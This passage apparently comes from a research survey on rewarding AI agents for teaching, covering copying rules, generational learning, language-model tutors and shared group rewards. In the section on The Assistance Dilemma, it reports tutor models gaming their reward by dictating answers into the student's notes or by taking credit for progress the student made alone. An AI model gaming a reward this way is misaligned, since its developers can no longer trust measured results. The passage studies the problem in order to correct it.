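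Copying the best also requires a measure of who is best, and learners using it may end up choosing unexpected agents. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, gave learners in a grid world five advisers trained to reach the same goal with different rewards. One adviser received 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, while a "conservative" one received 5 and lost 0.05. Learners were supposed to consult the adviser with the highest total reward so far. Across 1,250 runs, they chose the conservative adviser 93.16% of the time.

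Mesto and Cruz attribute this to the step penalties. A beginner wanders for a long time before it reaches the goal, so penalties dominate the early totals, and an adviser with small penalties looks good. But another of the five advisers received 10 for the goal and lost only 0.01 per step. Its goal reward was larger than the conservative adviser's and its step penalty smaller, so the stated rule should have favoured it. The advisers had also trained from different starting positions and with different amounts of random exploration, and either difference could have affected the quality of their advice. The rule may add to the concentration because it compares totals rather than averages, so an adviser that gets ahead early keeps being consulted and adding to its total.

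The finding also doesn't mean that students preferred worse advice. All five advisers had learned the same goal, and an adviser trained on a reward of 5 can learn as good a route as one trained on a reward of 100. The experiment is better evidence that a crude running total is a poor guide to whom to copy than that learners are naturally cautious.

In a separate experiment with a moving goal, Mesto and Cruz matched students to the right specialist. Learning failed badly unless advisers were available at least 60% of the time and correct at least 60% of the time. These thresholds would probably be lower with ordinary mistakes, because wrong advice in this experiment was always the worst available move.

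### Reinforcement learners that build on their predecessors

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* tests whether reinforcement learners can accumulate knowledge over generations when each agent is rewarded only for its own performance. A new agent learns in an environment that also contains one or more agents from the previous generation, which still act but no longer learn. The training objective does not reward imitation itself, so the new agent learns to use their behavior only if doing so raises its own reward.

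The experiments use two kinds of generation. In "in-weights" accumulation, a generation is an entire training run, in which each newcomer starts with random network weights and learns by changing them. In "in-context" accumulation, a generation is a single episode of several trials at the same problem. The weights stay fixed, and the agent learns by updating its internal memory. The researchers compare in-weights accumulation to acquiring a skill and in-context accumulation to gaining knowledge of a particular place or problem.

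An in-context learner must first acquire the ability to learn from others, which takes four steps:

1. An expert with access to information hidden from the learner acts in the same environment. The researchers corrupt some of that information, so the expert makes mistakes and the learner has a reason to check what it sees.
2. The learner gets K trials at each problem. In trial k, counting from zero, it can see the expert at any given moment with probability 1 − k/(K − 1). With four trials the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so by the last trial it must manage alone.
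3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the learner's weights to raise its reward over the trials.
4. The researchers freeze the weights, remove the expert and set a new problem. The agent that does best in its final trial becomes the model for the next generation, and repeats that trial while the newcomers watch, again with fading visibility.

In-weights accumulation does not require an expert. In each training run after the first, the probability that agents can see the previous generation's models falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

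Much of this method comes from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), in which Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to follow an expert between goals in a three-dimensional world. They too hid the expert part of the time so that the agents would not depend on it. Their work covered one handover, from an expert to a learner. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* removes the expert after training and repeats the handover, so that each new learner imitates the previous one.

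There were three tasks, all of which hide something that the agent must discover:

- Memory Sequence. The agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence of up to 24, gaining 1 for each correct guess and losing 1 for each wrong one.
- Goal Sequence. It visits three kinds of goal in a hidden order on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the 3 × 3 block of cells in front of it.
- Travelling Salesperson. It looks for a short route through 6 cities (in-context) or 24 cities (in-weights) without seeing all their positions.

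Accumulation succeeds if the last of G generations, each with T steps of experience, outperforms a single agent that has learned for G × T steps. The last generation did so on every task, averaged over ten repetitions. On Memory Sequence, in-weights learners needed one round of accumulation to beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations. On the Travelling Salesperson task they needed two rounds, though later generations added little. On Goal Sequence they beat a single agent trained for as long as four rounds of accumulation. The in-context learners also beat their single-lifetime counterparts, and on Memory Sequence they outperformed the faulty experts that had trained them.

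Some of the in-weights gain comes from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to overfit to its early experience and stop improving too soon. Periodically resetting the last layers of a single agent's network also helped on Memory Sequence. Combining resets with accumulation did better than either alone, so watching predecessors adds a benefit beyond that of the fresh start.

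The equal-experience comparison is not strictly equal, because it counts the steps of only one agent per generation, and each generation had three to eight. Where the best of them became the model for the next generation, the newcomers benefited from a search that the single agent never had. The in-context learners had also trained beside an expert, which is not part of standard training for the single-lifetime agents. The experiments are good evidence that a chain of learners can keep improving, but weaker evidence that a chain makes better use of the same total experience.

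On Memory Sequence, an expert that was too accurate reduced accumulation, because learners came to rely on it and explored too little for themselves. This was surprising because better demonstrations produce better students in ordinary imitation learning. When the expert was too erratic, learners had no reason to watch anyone. On Goal Sequence, where finding and following another agent is itself difficult, the best expert was more accurate than on Memory Sequence but still imperfect. Even with that expert, performance usually dipped slightly in the last trial or two, when learners could see little or nothing of it.

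On Goal Sequence, the researchers choose which agent to imitate by score. On Memory Sequence, new agents see the entire previous generation. The in-context version lists the older agents in order of performance, which is still a strong hint about which ones are worth imitating. The in-weights version gives no such hint, so the learner has to find out by observation.

In the in-context experiments, the model can't teach because the researchers hide the newcomers from it. The scheme rewards agents for learning from others and for performing well alone at the end, so any benefit to their successors is a by-product.

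Edward Hughes of DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper, later applied generational copying to language models in the simulation with Vallinder described earlier. Strategies in that simulation are written, so newcomers don't have to work out what another agent knows from its movements.

### How copying uses up variety

Several of these experiments suggest that copying can go too far. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, derive how quickly this happens. Their theory is meant for large groups of very simple robots with no central controller. Each robot's policy is a few adjustable numbers, such as how strongly it responds to a force. Its memory is a running average of its recent observations, from which it calculates its reward.

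When two robots *i* and *j* meet, *i* becomes the "teacher" with probability

p = ½ · (1 + tanh[α · (R_i − R_j)])

where R stands for reward and α for how sharply the robots respond to a difference. The other robot then copies the teacher's policy and memory. If the rewards are equal, each has an even chance. If α is 1 and *i* is ahead by 0.5, it becomes the teacher 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 1, 88% of the time. A robot that gave up 0.5 of its reward to make itself easier to copy would therefore lose 73% of its meetings with otherwise equal robots, and each time it would take on the policy of a robot that makes no such effort.

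For small differences in reward, the effective teaching rate is 2 · λ · α · A, where λ is the basic rate of exchanges between neighbours and A is the area within which robots can communicate. Multiplying this rate by the density of robots gives the speed at which the population responds to differences in reward. At that speed, policies that earn more than average replace those that earn less. Jung and colleagues point out that this dynamic is close to the replicator equation, which describes natural selection among competing strategies. A policy can spread by being copied even though the robot that carries it gains no reward from the copying.

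Random changes to policies, which they call mutations, also occur at a low rate D. If reward falls off with the square of the distance from a best policy P*, two equations describe the population:

dμ/dt = −L · v · (μ − P*)

dv/dt = −L · v² + 2D

Here μ is the average policy and v is the variance, which measures how much policies differ. L combines the population's response speed with how steeply reward falls away from P*. In the first equation, the population improves in proportion to its variance. In the second, copying reduces the variance and only mutation restores it.

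With L = 1 and a starting variance of 1, a population without mutation closes 90% of its distance from the best policy in 9 units of time, but its variance also falls by 90%. By time 99 the variance is 0.01. If the best policy then moves, closing 90% of the new distance takes 900 units, a hundred times as long as before. With mutation at D = 0.005, the variance never falls below 0.1, and the population closes 90% of the new distance in about 23 units. These equations treat the population as infinite. A finite population that only copies does even worse, because it can never regain a policy once no agent uses it, and it may end with a single policy and no way to improve.

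Mutation also keeps some robots away from the best policy. In this model, the population's final variance is √(2D/L) and its settling time is 1/√(2DL). Cutting D from 0.005 to 0.00005 reduces the final variance from 0.1 to 0.01 but lengthens the settling time from 10 to 100. Changing D alone therefore improves one and worsens the other. Raising L, for example through more frequent exchanges, improves both, provided that the robots' memories have time to reflect their current policies.

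Frequent copying can lead the population to the wrong policy. Jung and colleagues show this with robots that should drift at a target speed of 2. A robot that responds more strongly to the driving force moves faster but also more erratically. Since reward falls with the square of the error, an erratic robot earns less on average than a steady one with the same mean speed. The population settles slightly below the target, at 1.95 for one set of values, because slower robots earn more consistent rewards. Mesto and Cruz report similar caution, but here the cause is known. The effect comes from the curved reward and would vanish if reward rose linearly with speed.

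More frequent copying pushed the robots further below the target. A student copies its teacher's memory as well as its policy, so for a while its reward reflects the teacher's experience instead of its own, and other robots may copy it because of that reward. When Jung and colleagues let students keep their own memories, the final policy no longer depended on how often the robots copied one another.

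## Rewarding a teacher for what its student learns

Copying the best performers gives an agent no reward for helping others to learn. The most direct remedy is to make the student's improvement the teacher's reward:

R = p_after − p_before

Here p_before is the student's chance of passing a test before the lesson, and p_after is its chance afterwards. If a student solves 30% of test problems before the lesson and 50% after, the teacher's reward is 0.2. If the student learns nothing, the reward is 0, however well the teacher itself performs.

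A typical training loop has five steps:

1. The student attempts the test several times, and the training program records its success rate.
2. The teacher gives a lesson. Its choices are partly random, so repeated lessons on the same problem differ.
3. The student attempts the test again, and the program subtracts the first success rate from the second.
4. The program returns the student to its original state and repeats steps 2 and 3 with other lessons on the same problem.
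5. The training algorithm makes the choices in lessons with above-average rewards more probable, and those in the other lessons less probable.

The teacher's reward arrives only after the lesson and the test, and it is a single number covering every choice the teacher made. It is also noisy. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of passing each attempt at the test, before and after a useless lesson. With 16 attempts each time, the measured gain has a standard error of 0.18, so the lesson will often seem to have helped or harmed a lot. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 attempts before the lesson and 200 after it. Training can still make progress because it averages over many lessons, but every attempt takes computing time.

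If every lesson starts with the same unchanging student, subtracting the student's earlier score makes little difference. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Sherpa* (2026), the teacher can't affect that score, so whatever maximises the later score also maximises the gain. The subtraction matters when a developer compares teachers that had different students. A teacher whose students rise from 30% to 60% has raised their scores six times as much as one whose students rise from 85% to 90%, even though their final scores are lower.

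### Two learners that advise each other

In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to advise each other while both were still learning. Each agent had one policy for the task, another for deciding when to ask for advice, and a third for deciding what to advise.

Before acting, an agent decides whether to ask its partner for advice, based on how much reward it expects from each possible action. If it asks, the partner sees the same situation, along with the asker's expected rewards and its own, and either suggests an action or declines. The asker takes the suggested action in place of its own and learns from the result. Either agent can ask or advise at any moment, or do both at once.

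Training alternates between two phases. In the first, both agents learn the task from scratch with the current advising policies. In the second, the algorithm improves those policies by rewarding advice according to how much the advised agent learned. The asker and the adviser receive the same reward for each exchange, and training adds up the rewards for advice in both directions. Each run of the first phase takes 50 to 150 rounds of task learning, even in these small games.

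Omidshafiei and colleagues first show that if an adviser earns the ordinary task reward, it maximises that reward by always suggesting the best action. The pair scores well as long as the advice continues, but the student never tries the alternatives and plays badly once it is alone.

They then compared several measures of learning. The table gives the average final performance under two of these measures, and for agents that learned without advice.

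| Reward for advice | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Actual performance after learning minus performance before | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 if the student's own estimate of its future reward passes a threshold | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

In the repeated game, two agents coordinate their choices over five moves. In the other two games, they must reach opposite goals in a corridor or a room. The before-and-after reward was worse than no advice in two of the three games, although results varied widely between runs. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute this to the reward's high variance. Measuring the change also requires extra games after each piece of advice. The threshold probably works better because it filters out small random differences, but it relies on the student's own estimate, so an overconfident student could earn its adviser a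 reward without having learned much.

When the experimenters imposed a penalty of 0.5 for each piece of advice in the hallway game, one agent did most of the advising and the other largely stopped. They tested only two agents at a time. With more, a student would also have to choose between conflicting suggestions, a problem they leave for later work.

### Languages that newcomers learn quickly

A training scheme can favour easy lessons without measuring what any student has learned. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019), a "speaker" network invents a language for a "listener" network. The speaker sees one of 32 objects, which differ in colour and shape, and sends two symbols. The listener tries to pick the object from five candidates. Both receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks correctly and 0 otherwise.

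In one version, the same speaker and listener trained together for 300,000 iterations. In the other, Li and Bowling replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 iterations, so the speaker had to teach its language to 50 listeners in turn. Both versions ended with the same success rate, about 97%. Li and Bowling then froze each speaker and trained 30 new listeners with it. The new listeners learned faster from speakers whose listeners had been regularly replaced.

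The languages of these speakers were also more regular, as measured by topographic similarity, the extent to which similar objects receive similar messages. A language with one symbol for each colour and another for each shape scores 1. The average rose to 0.59 with replacements and fell to 0.51 without them. The difference is modest but reliable, since the researchers repeated each version 1,000 times.

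The researchers expected a larger group of listeners, replaced one at a time, to strengthen the effect, but the effect weakened. With ten listeners replaced this way, the score stayed near 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59.

Li and Bowling attribute the effect to a small bonus in the speaker's training objective for varying its messages. When the speaker's only listener is new, success drops to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Varying its messages then does little further harm to the speaker's success, so it can drift towards ones that the newcomer learns quickly. If nine of ten listeners already know the language, success drops only to about 82%, and the speaker has good reason to keep the language as it is. When the researchers halved the bonus, the effect was too small to show. Regular turnover therefore favours teachable languages only if newcomers lower the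 speaker's success enough and the speaker still varies its messages.

### Getting a tutor to stop telling the answer

When the teacher is a language model, the main difficulty is keeping it from giving away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) rewarded an earlier tutor, TutorRL, when a student model solved the problem the two had just discussed, with the discussion still in view. The easiest way for the tutor to succeed was to state the solution, so the researchers had to add a penalty for this and balance it against the reward.

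Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, change the test instead. The title refers to a trade-off in human tutoring, where a student with too little help gets stuck and one with too much leaves the work to the tutor. They set three conditions for a reward that favours teaching over telling:

- Transfer. The test uses a new variant of the problem. If the lesson was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test asks about 34,034.
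- Student's notes only. The student can reread what it wrote during the lesson, but the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)".
- A cost for telling. Another language model judges the lesson. If the tutor handed over the solution, made a factual error or left a student's error standing, it receives −0.2 whatever the student learned.

Lessons that pass the judge earn a normalised gain:

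Δ = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before) if the student improved

Δ = p_after − p_before otherwise

A student that rises from 0.25 to 0.55 has gained 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so the tutor earns 0.4. If the student instead falls to 0.10, the tutor loses 0.15. The program also reduces positive rewards when the tutor's replies or private reasoning run too long.

The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024 whose weights stay fixed. It attempts each variant 16 times before training begins and 16 times after every lesson. A training step includes 256 lessons, which require 4,096 test attempts and 1,536 calls to the judge. A run of 100 steps takes 10 to 12 hours on eight high-end processors, plus other machines that run the student and the judge.

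Macina and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen model with the same settings and called the resulting models EDUARDO. The table shows each model before and after training. The first two measures come from tutoring the student used in training on 494 new problems. The last measure is how often a scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's reply at the same point in a recorded maths lesson.

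| Size (billions of parameters) | Student's gain | Lessons that hand over the solution | Replies rated above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% |
| 9 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% |
| 14 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% |
| 27 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% |

The smallest model's starting figures are unreliable because 70% of its replies reached the student empty after its reasoning used up the space. Some of its improvement may come from learning to finish a reply. For the 9- and 14-billion-parameter models, the change in the student's gain is within the margin of error. The evidence for better teaching is strongest for the largest model, but its rating fell from 84% to 82% in a second set of recorded lessons.

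Macina and colleagues also trained the smallest model with one condition missing at a time.

| Version | Student's gain | Lessons that hand over the solution | Replies rated above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty from the judge | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible during the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

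The student gains about as much in every version, even when the tutor usually gives the solution away. Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem can remove the advantage of giving the solution away, but only the penalty makes it worse than teaching. Without a disadvantage, the habit can survive training by reward, just as help that doesn't harm the helper can. The evidence for hiding the tutor's words is weaker, because the version without this condition had 27% of replies left empty and 40% of lessons cut short. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once and at one size, so they don't claim to have shown that all three conditions are necessary.

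The tutor's words can also get past the hiding rule. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put it into the student's own notes. Others contributed almost nothing and were rewarded for progress the student made alone. The judge now rejects dictated answers and lessons in which the tutor doesn't try to teach. Even so, the measured gain is a poor way to rank tutors. TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of lessons, yet its students still gained 0.13. The model it started from gave away the solution in 93% of lessons, and its students gained 0.14.

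Macina and colleagues therefore rely more on outside tests. One, TutorMoments, replays situations from real tutoring sessions with a different student model. On this test, the largest EDUARDO model asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0% before training, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The reward has no term for justification, but the training prompt includes the claim that students best remember what they put into their own words, so the reward may not be the only cause of this change.

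With a plain prompt, EDUARDO scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models on supporting the student and on avoiding too much help, though Claude scored slightly higher on pushing for rigour. When the prompt stated what the graders wanted, all three scored clearly higher than EDUARDO on rigour and on avoiding too much help. Their weaker results with the plain prompt were partly due to the prompt not specifying what kind of tutoring the graders wanted.

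Good tutors set their students independent work, but training also reduced the share of moves that did this to zero. Such work helps students over many problems, but each of these lessons ends in a test on only one, so the reward doesn't measure this benefit. This is a form of teaching to the test. Testing on a better variant of the same problem wouldn't fix it, because the reward would have to measure the student's learning over a longer period.

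The work covers only mathematics, and no human students took part. A frozen language model makes real mistakes, but it has no feelings or long-term memory, and a lesson affects it only as text it can reread. Macina and colleagues also warn that a tutor trained with one such student may overfit to that student's errors.

### Fitting one student's quirks

*Sherpa* gives an idea of how serious that overfitting can be. The teacher is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and its students all run on one with 1.7 billion. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on the problem they discussed, from before the lesson to after it.

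A program creates different kinds of student by checking each of the teacher's messages before it reaches the student model. Six kinds each accept only messages that fit one preference, such as explaining why a step is true or comparing alternatives. A seventh kind has no preference. The program also blocks any message that contains the final answer. When it blocks a message, it sends the teacher a short complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan.

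| Teacher | Average accuracy, all seven kinds | Accuracy, students with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only with students that have no preference | 52.0% | 63.1% |
| Trained with four kinds of student | 69.0% | 76.2% |

The students averaged 36% without help and 48.6% with an untrained teacher, so training a teacher with a single kind of student added little overall. The teacher trained with four kinds did better, even with the students that the other teacher had specialised in. With the three kinds that neither teacher had met, its students scored 65.1%, compared with 48.3% for the other teacher's.

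Varied students clearly helped, but the size of the benefit depends on how Xu and colleagues built them. The students refuse unsuitable help and say what they want, so the teacher may have learned mainly to follow requests. Human learners often can't state their needs so clearly. The test also repeats the problem from the lesson, and the student can still see every message it accepted. A teacher can work through everything except the final answer, so the student may need only the last step. The accuracies don't show whether the student could solve another problem of the same type.

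Ninety-six high-school teachers compared replies from the trained and untrained models and preferred the trained model's in 79.6% of comparisons, excluding ties. However, they judged single replies, and the comparison didn't measure whether any pupil learned. On a separate benchmark, the average score for teaching replies rose from 52.5% to 79.2%, but accuracy at locating a student's mistake fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

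Xu and colleagues found that penalising blocked messages made the teacher worse. With a penalty of 0.5, the average score for teaching replies fell from 79.2% to 66.0%. This seems to contradict *The Assistance Dilemma*, where removing the penalty was harmful. The results probably differ because *Sherpa* blocks messages that give away the answer before they reach the student, so those messages cannot help to earn a reward. EDUARDO's student does receive the solution when the tutor states it, so only the penalty discourages the tutor from giving it away.

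### Explanations that train other models

The tutors so far teach within a conversation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a teacher to write explanations from which other models will later learn by distillation. The teacher receives both the question and its correct solution, and it has to write the reasoning that connects them. Its reward is

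r = U − λ · D

U measures how probable the correct solution is to the student after it reads the explanation, using the log probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the solution. D measures how much less probable the explanation is to a student that has seen only the question than to a teacher that has also seen the solution, and λ sets the weight of D. Without D, the teacher could raise U just by repeating the solution, so D penalizes steps that make sense only to a reader who already has the solution. Both terms combine an average over the tokens with the value for the worst single token, so one incomprehensible step lowers the reward noticeably even in a long explanation.

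The formula leaves out the student's probability for the solution before it reads the explanation. That probability is the same whatever the teacher writes, so subtracting it wouldn't change which explanation is best. This reward also takes much less compute than repeated tests, because the student only has to read the explanation and the solution. Even a poor explanation gets a graded score instead of a plain failure.

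Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and then used its explanations to train new students. For comparison, other students learned from cleaned-up reasoning by DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Student size and number of examples | Before training | After R1's reasoning | After the small teacher's explanations |
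|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 1,000 examples | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion, 17,000 examples | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion, 1,000 examples | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion, 17,000 examples | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's advantage over R1 is convincing with 1,000 examples but less so with 17,000. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, and at 17,000 examples the small teacher's students of either size solved one more of them than R1's students did.

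Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations for each question, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations performed better, with a correlation above 0.89. The reward therefore predicts learning, even though it is calculated from a student that reads the explanation without updating its weights. A student trained on the explanations could also pick up traits that the reward doesn't measure.

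These results distinguish teaching skill from task skill. The teacher was given the solutions, and it helped students more than four times its size. Selection for solving problems unaided could easily have eliminated it.

In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher continues a student's half-finished reasoning and earns a reward if it reaches the right answer. This may make the teacher's examples more useful to that student, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the student learns anything.

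### Showing a task and doing it

A demonstrator can also teach through the way it performs a task, without any explanation. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a mathematical account of the difference. An agent that is just doing a task takes efficient actions. An observer that sees its path j can use Bayes' rule to work out which goal or reward R it is probably pursuing:

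P_observe(R | j) = P_do(j | R) · P(R) / Σ_R′ P_do(j | R′) · P(R′)

An agent that is showing the task prefers paths from which the observer will draw the right conclusion:

P_show(j | R) = P_observe(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observe(R | j′)^α

The number α sets how strongly an agent that is showing its goal prefers moves that reveal it. Suppose an agent can reach goal A equally well by going up first or right first, while an agent heading for goal B goes right first 90% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer gives A a probability of 0.83 after seeing a move up, but only 0.36 after seeing a move right. An agent that is just trying to reach A goes up first half the time. An agent that is also showing that its goal is A goes up first 70% of the time if α is 1, and 97% if α is 4.

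Ho and colleagues tested this with people. In their first experiment, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Out of three trials for each of two goals, the second group chose the more informative route 1.82 times on average, and the first group 1.05 times.

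In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and stepping on others lost points. People showing the task wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. A standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour learned the true values better from the showing group, although it assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task.

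These detours did not reduce the score, and the two groups won about the same amount. In a task that deducts points for every step, a detour would lower the demonstrator's score, so that score alone would give it no reason to take one. Rewarding the demonstrator for what the student learns gives it a reason to take the clearer route.

The same idea can guide the choice of a single hint. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues showed language models a map of connected points with rewards, along with the path that a learner had taken. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the model could reveal one. The best hint x has the largest expected gain:

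U(x) = Σ_T P(T | path) · [V(T + x) − V(T)]

T is a set of connections that the learner might know, and V is the reward from the best path the learner could find using them. The teacher again uses the before-and-after difference, but predicts it instead of measuring it. If one connection would add 10 points and there is a 30% chance that the learner doesn't know it, the expected gain is 3 points. If another would add 5 points and there is an 80% chance that the learner doesn't know it, the expected gain is 4 points, so the second connection is the better hint even though it would add fewer points.

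For most of the language models that Harootonian and colleagues tested, this formula predicted the choices better than simpler rules did. People were more divided, and some just pointed to high rewards. The researchers then asked the models, before choosing a hint, to mark three connections the learner might not know. The models marked sensible ones, but their hints didn't reliably improve, and some models did worse.

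Predicting a student's gain requires no test attempts and avoids the noise of measuring it. But the prediction is only as accurate as the teacher's model of the student. The learner in this task always takes the best path it knows. A teacher that assumed the same of a less rational student would choose the wrong hints and have no test results to correct the mistake.

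## Shared rewards and helping among agents trained together

With a group reward, the developer rewards each agent partly according to how well the whole group does. An agent that helps another therefore gets some of the benefit back, whether it helped by teaching, passing on a fact or doing a chore. Unlike rewarding a teacher for its student's progress, this doesn't require anyone to decide who the teacher is or to test the student.

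### How much of the reward the group has to share

A common scheme mixes an agent's own reward with the group's average:

r_i = (1 − t) · s_i + t · m

Here s_i is agent i's own score, m is the mean score of the group (including agent i), and t is a number from 0 to 1. At t = 0 each agent is rewarded only for its own score, and at t = 1 all agents receive the same reward.

Suppose one of five agents can share something it knows. Sharing costs it 1 point and gives each of the other four 2 points. The group gains 7 points in total, so the mean rises by 1.4. The sharer's reward changes by

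−1 · (1 − t) + 1.4 · t = 2.4 · t − 1

This is positive when t exceeds about 0.42. Below that, training makes sharing rarer even though sharing benefits the group. At the threshold, a point for another agent is worth one eighth as much to the sharer as a point of its own, so t plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Setting t to 0.5 also removes the free-rider problem. An agent that stops sharing loses 0.2 whatever the others do, so no agent has to rely on the others sharing in return.

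Larger groups can make this harder. In a group of fifty where the knowledge still reaches only four others, the mean reward rises by 0.14 instead of 1.4, so t has to exceed 0.88.

Random variation in the scores also affects how easily training detects a benefit. Suppose every agent's score varies independently by the same amount. The sharer gains only 0.2 at t = 0.5, compared with 1.4 at t = 1, and the training algorithm needs about a hundred times as many trials to detect the benefit equally reliably. Skills that help only the agent itself are harder to detect at t = 1 than at t = 0. At t = 1, an agent that raises its own score by 1 raises its reward by only 0.2, and that reward also varies with the scores of the other four agents. The algorithm therefore needs five times as many trials to detect the improvement as it would at t = 0.

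OpenAI met this trade-off when it trained agents to play Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five characters called heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls t "team spirit". The researchers ultimately wanted agents that maximise the team's success, which means t = 1, but they found that lower values reduced the noise early in training and gave each hero a clearer reward for learning to fight. Some rewards, including the one for winning, went to every hero on the team even at t = 0.

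If t starts below the threshold, training at first discourages knowledge sharing, and agents may have stopped trying it by the time t is high enough for training to reward it.

### Evolving the reward itself

Someone has to choose t in the mixed reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead used evolution to set how much each agent's reward depended on the rewards of others. Their agents played two five-player games. In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so players who pick them as fast as possible ruin the supply for everyone.

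Each agent had two parts:

- A policy network chose its actions. It learned by reinforcement learning, and the training program also copied policy networks with high individual scores.
- A much smaller reward network took in the rewards that all five players had recently received, and added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward. It did not learn during play. It changed only by evolution, through copying and mutation.

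In the main version, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and the network's fitness was the group's total score. A reward network that made its players do the cleaning got credit for all the apples that grew as a result. A player that left the cleaning to others might collect more apples and have its policy copied, but this could not help a rival reward network, because everyone in the game had the same one. All the variation in reward networks was between groups, so F was 1 in the earlier condition for selection between groups, F · B > C.

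Without any reward network, the group's score in Cleanup fell to zero. Agents that each had their own reward network, with fitness based on their individual scores, did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues say that unshared networks tend to evolve selfishly. Groups with a shared network did about as well as agents with a reward designed by hand for such games.

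The unshared networks also had a different measure of fitness, so the comparison changes two things at once. A further test could give five players separate reward networks and credit each network with the group's total. That would show how much of the gain came from sharing the network and how much from scoring networks by the group's total.

Separate reward networks did succeed when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together, but grouping them without reward networks didn't help. Grouping also requires a reliable measure of which agents are cooperative, while a shared reward network doesn't.

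The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward an agent when other players were rewarded, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule that also discouraged overpicking. A single value of t might therefore suit one game and not the other. The agents also knew one another's rewards exactly, which is rare in real systems.

Teaching would probably be harder to produce this way than cleaning. The agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a benefit that arrived 500 steps after a lesson would count for less than 1% of its value.

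### Help that leaves no trace

Agents can fail to learn a helpful act even when it doesn't reduce their own reward and everyone gains from it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) shows this with two agents on a small grid. Each agent sees only the nine cells around its position. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and if both doors are open, each agent earns another 1.

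The first agent to find the key therefore has to open its door and then drop the key for the other. It loses nothing by doing so, because it no longer needs the key. But the second agent can't tell whether the first agent left the key there or nobody had touched it. Malenfant and Richards call this a "hidden gift".

The agents were trained with nine algorithms, including several designed to work out how much each agent contributes to a shared reward. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents almost completely stopped dropping the key.

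The timing of the rewards helps explain this. An agent that drops the key before using it risks losing the 0.5 for its own door. An agent that drops it afterwards gains only if the other agent picks it up and finds the right door within the time limit. If that happened 5% of the time early in training, dropping the key would earn an average of 0.05, and the reward would come long after the drop. Training can therefore make drops rarer before the other agent has learned to use dropped keys, which also gives that agent fewer chances to learn.

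Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference, but telling them which action they had just taken helped only those trained with plain policy gradients, the simplest algorithm. These agents also had a memory, so they could connect a dropped key to the reward that followed. The more elaborate algorithms still failed, and Malenfant and Richards do not fully explain why.

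Even the successful agents varied widely in how often they opened both doors. The reward for dropping the key depends on what the other agent does, and the other agent is still learning. Ordinary policy gradient training changes an agent's network in the direction

E[∇ log π(a | o) · Q(o, a)]

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, Q is the reward the agent expects to follow, and ∇ shows how a small change to the network affects the expression after it. The formula makes actions with a higher expected reward more probable. Malenfant and Richards add a correction for how the collective reward changes as the agents' policies change:

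Ψ · ∇_j ∇_i J_c, where Ψ = 1 / E[log π_c(a | o)]

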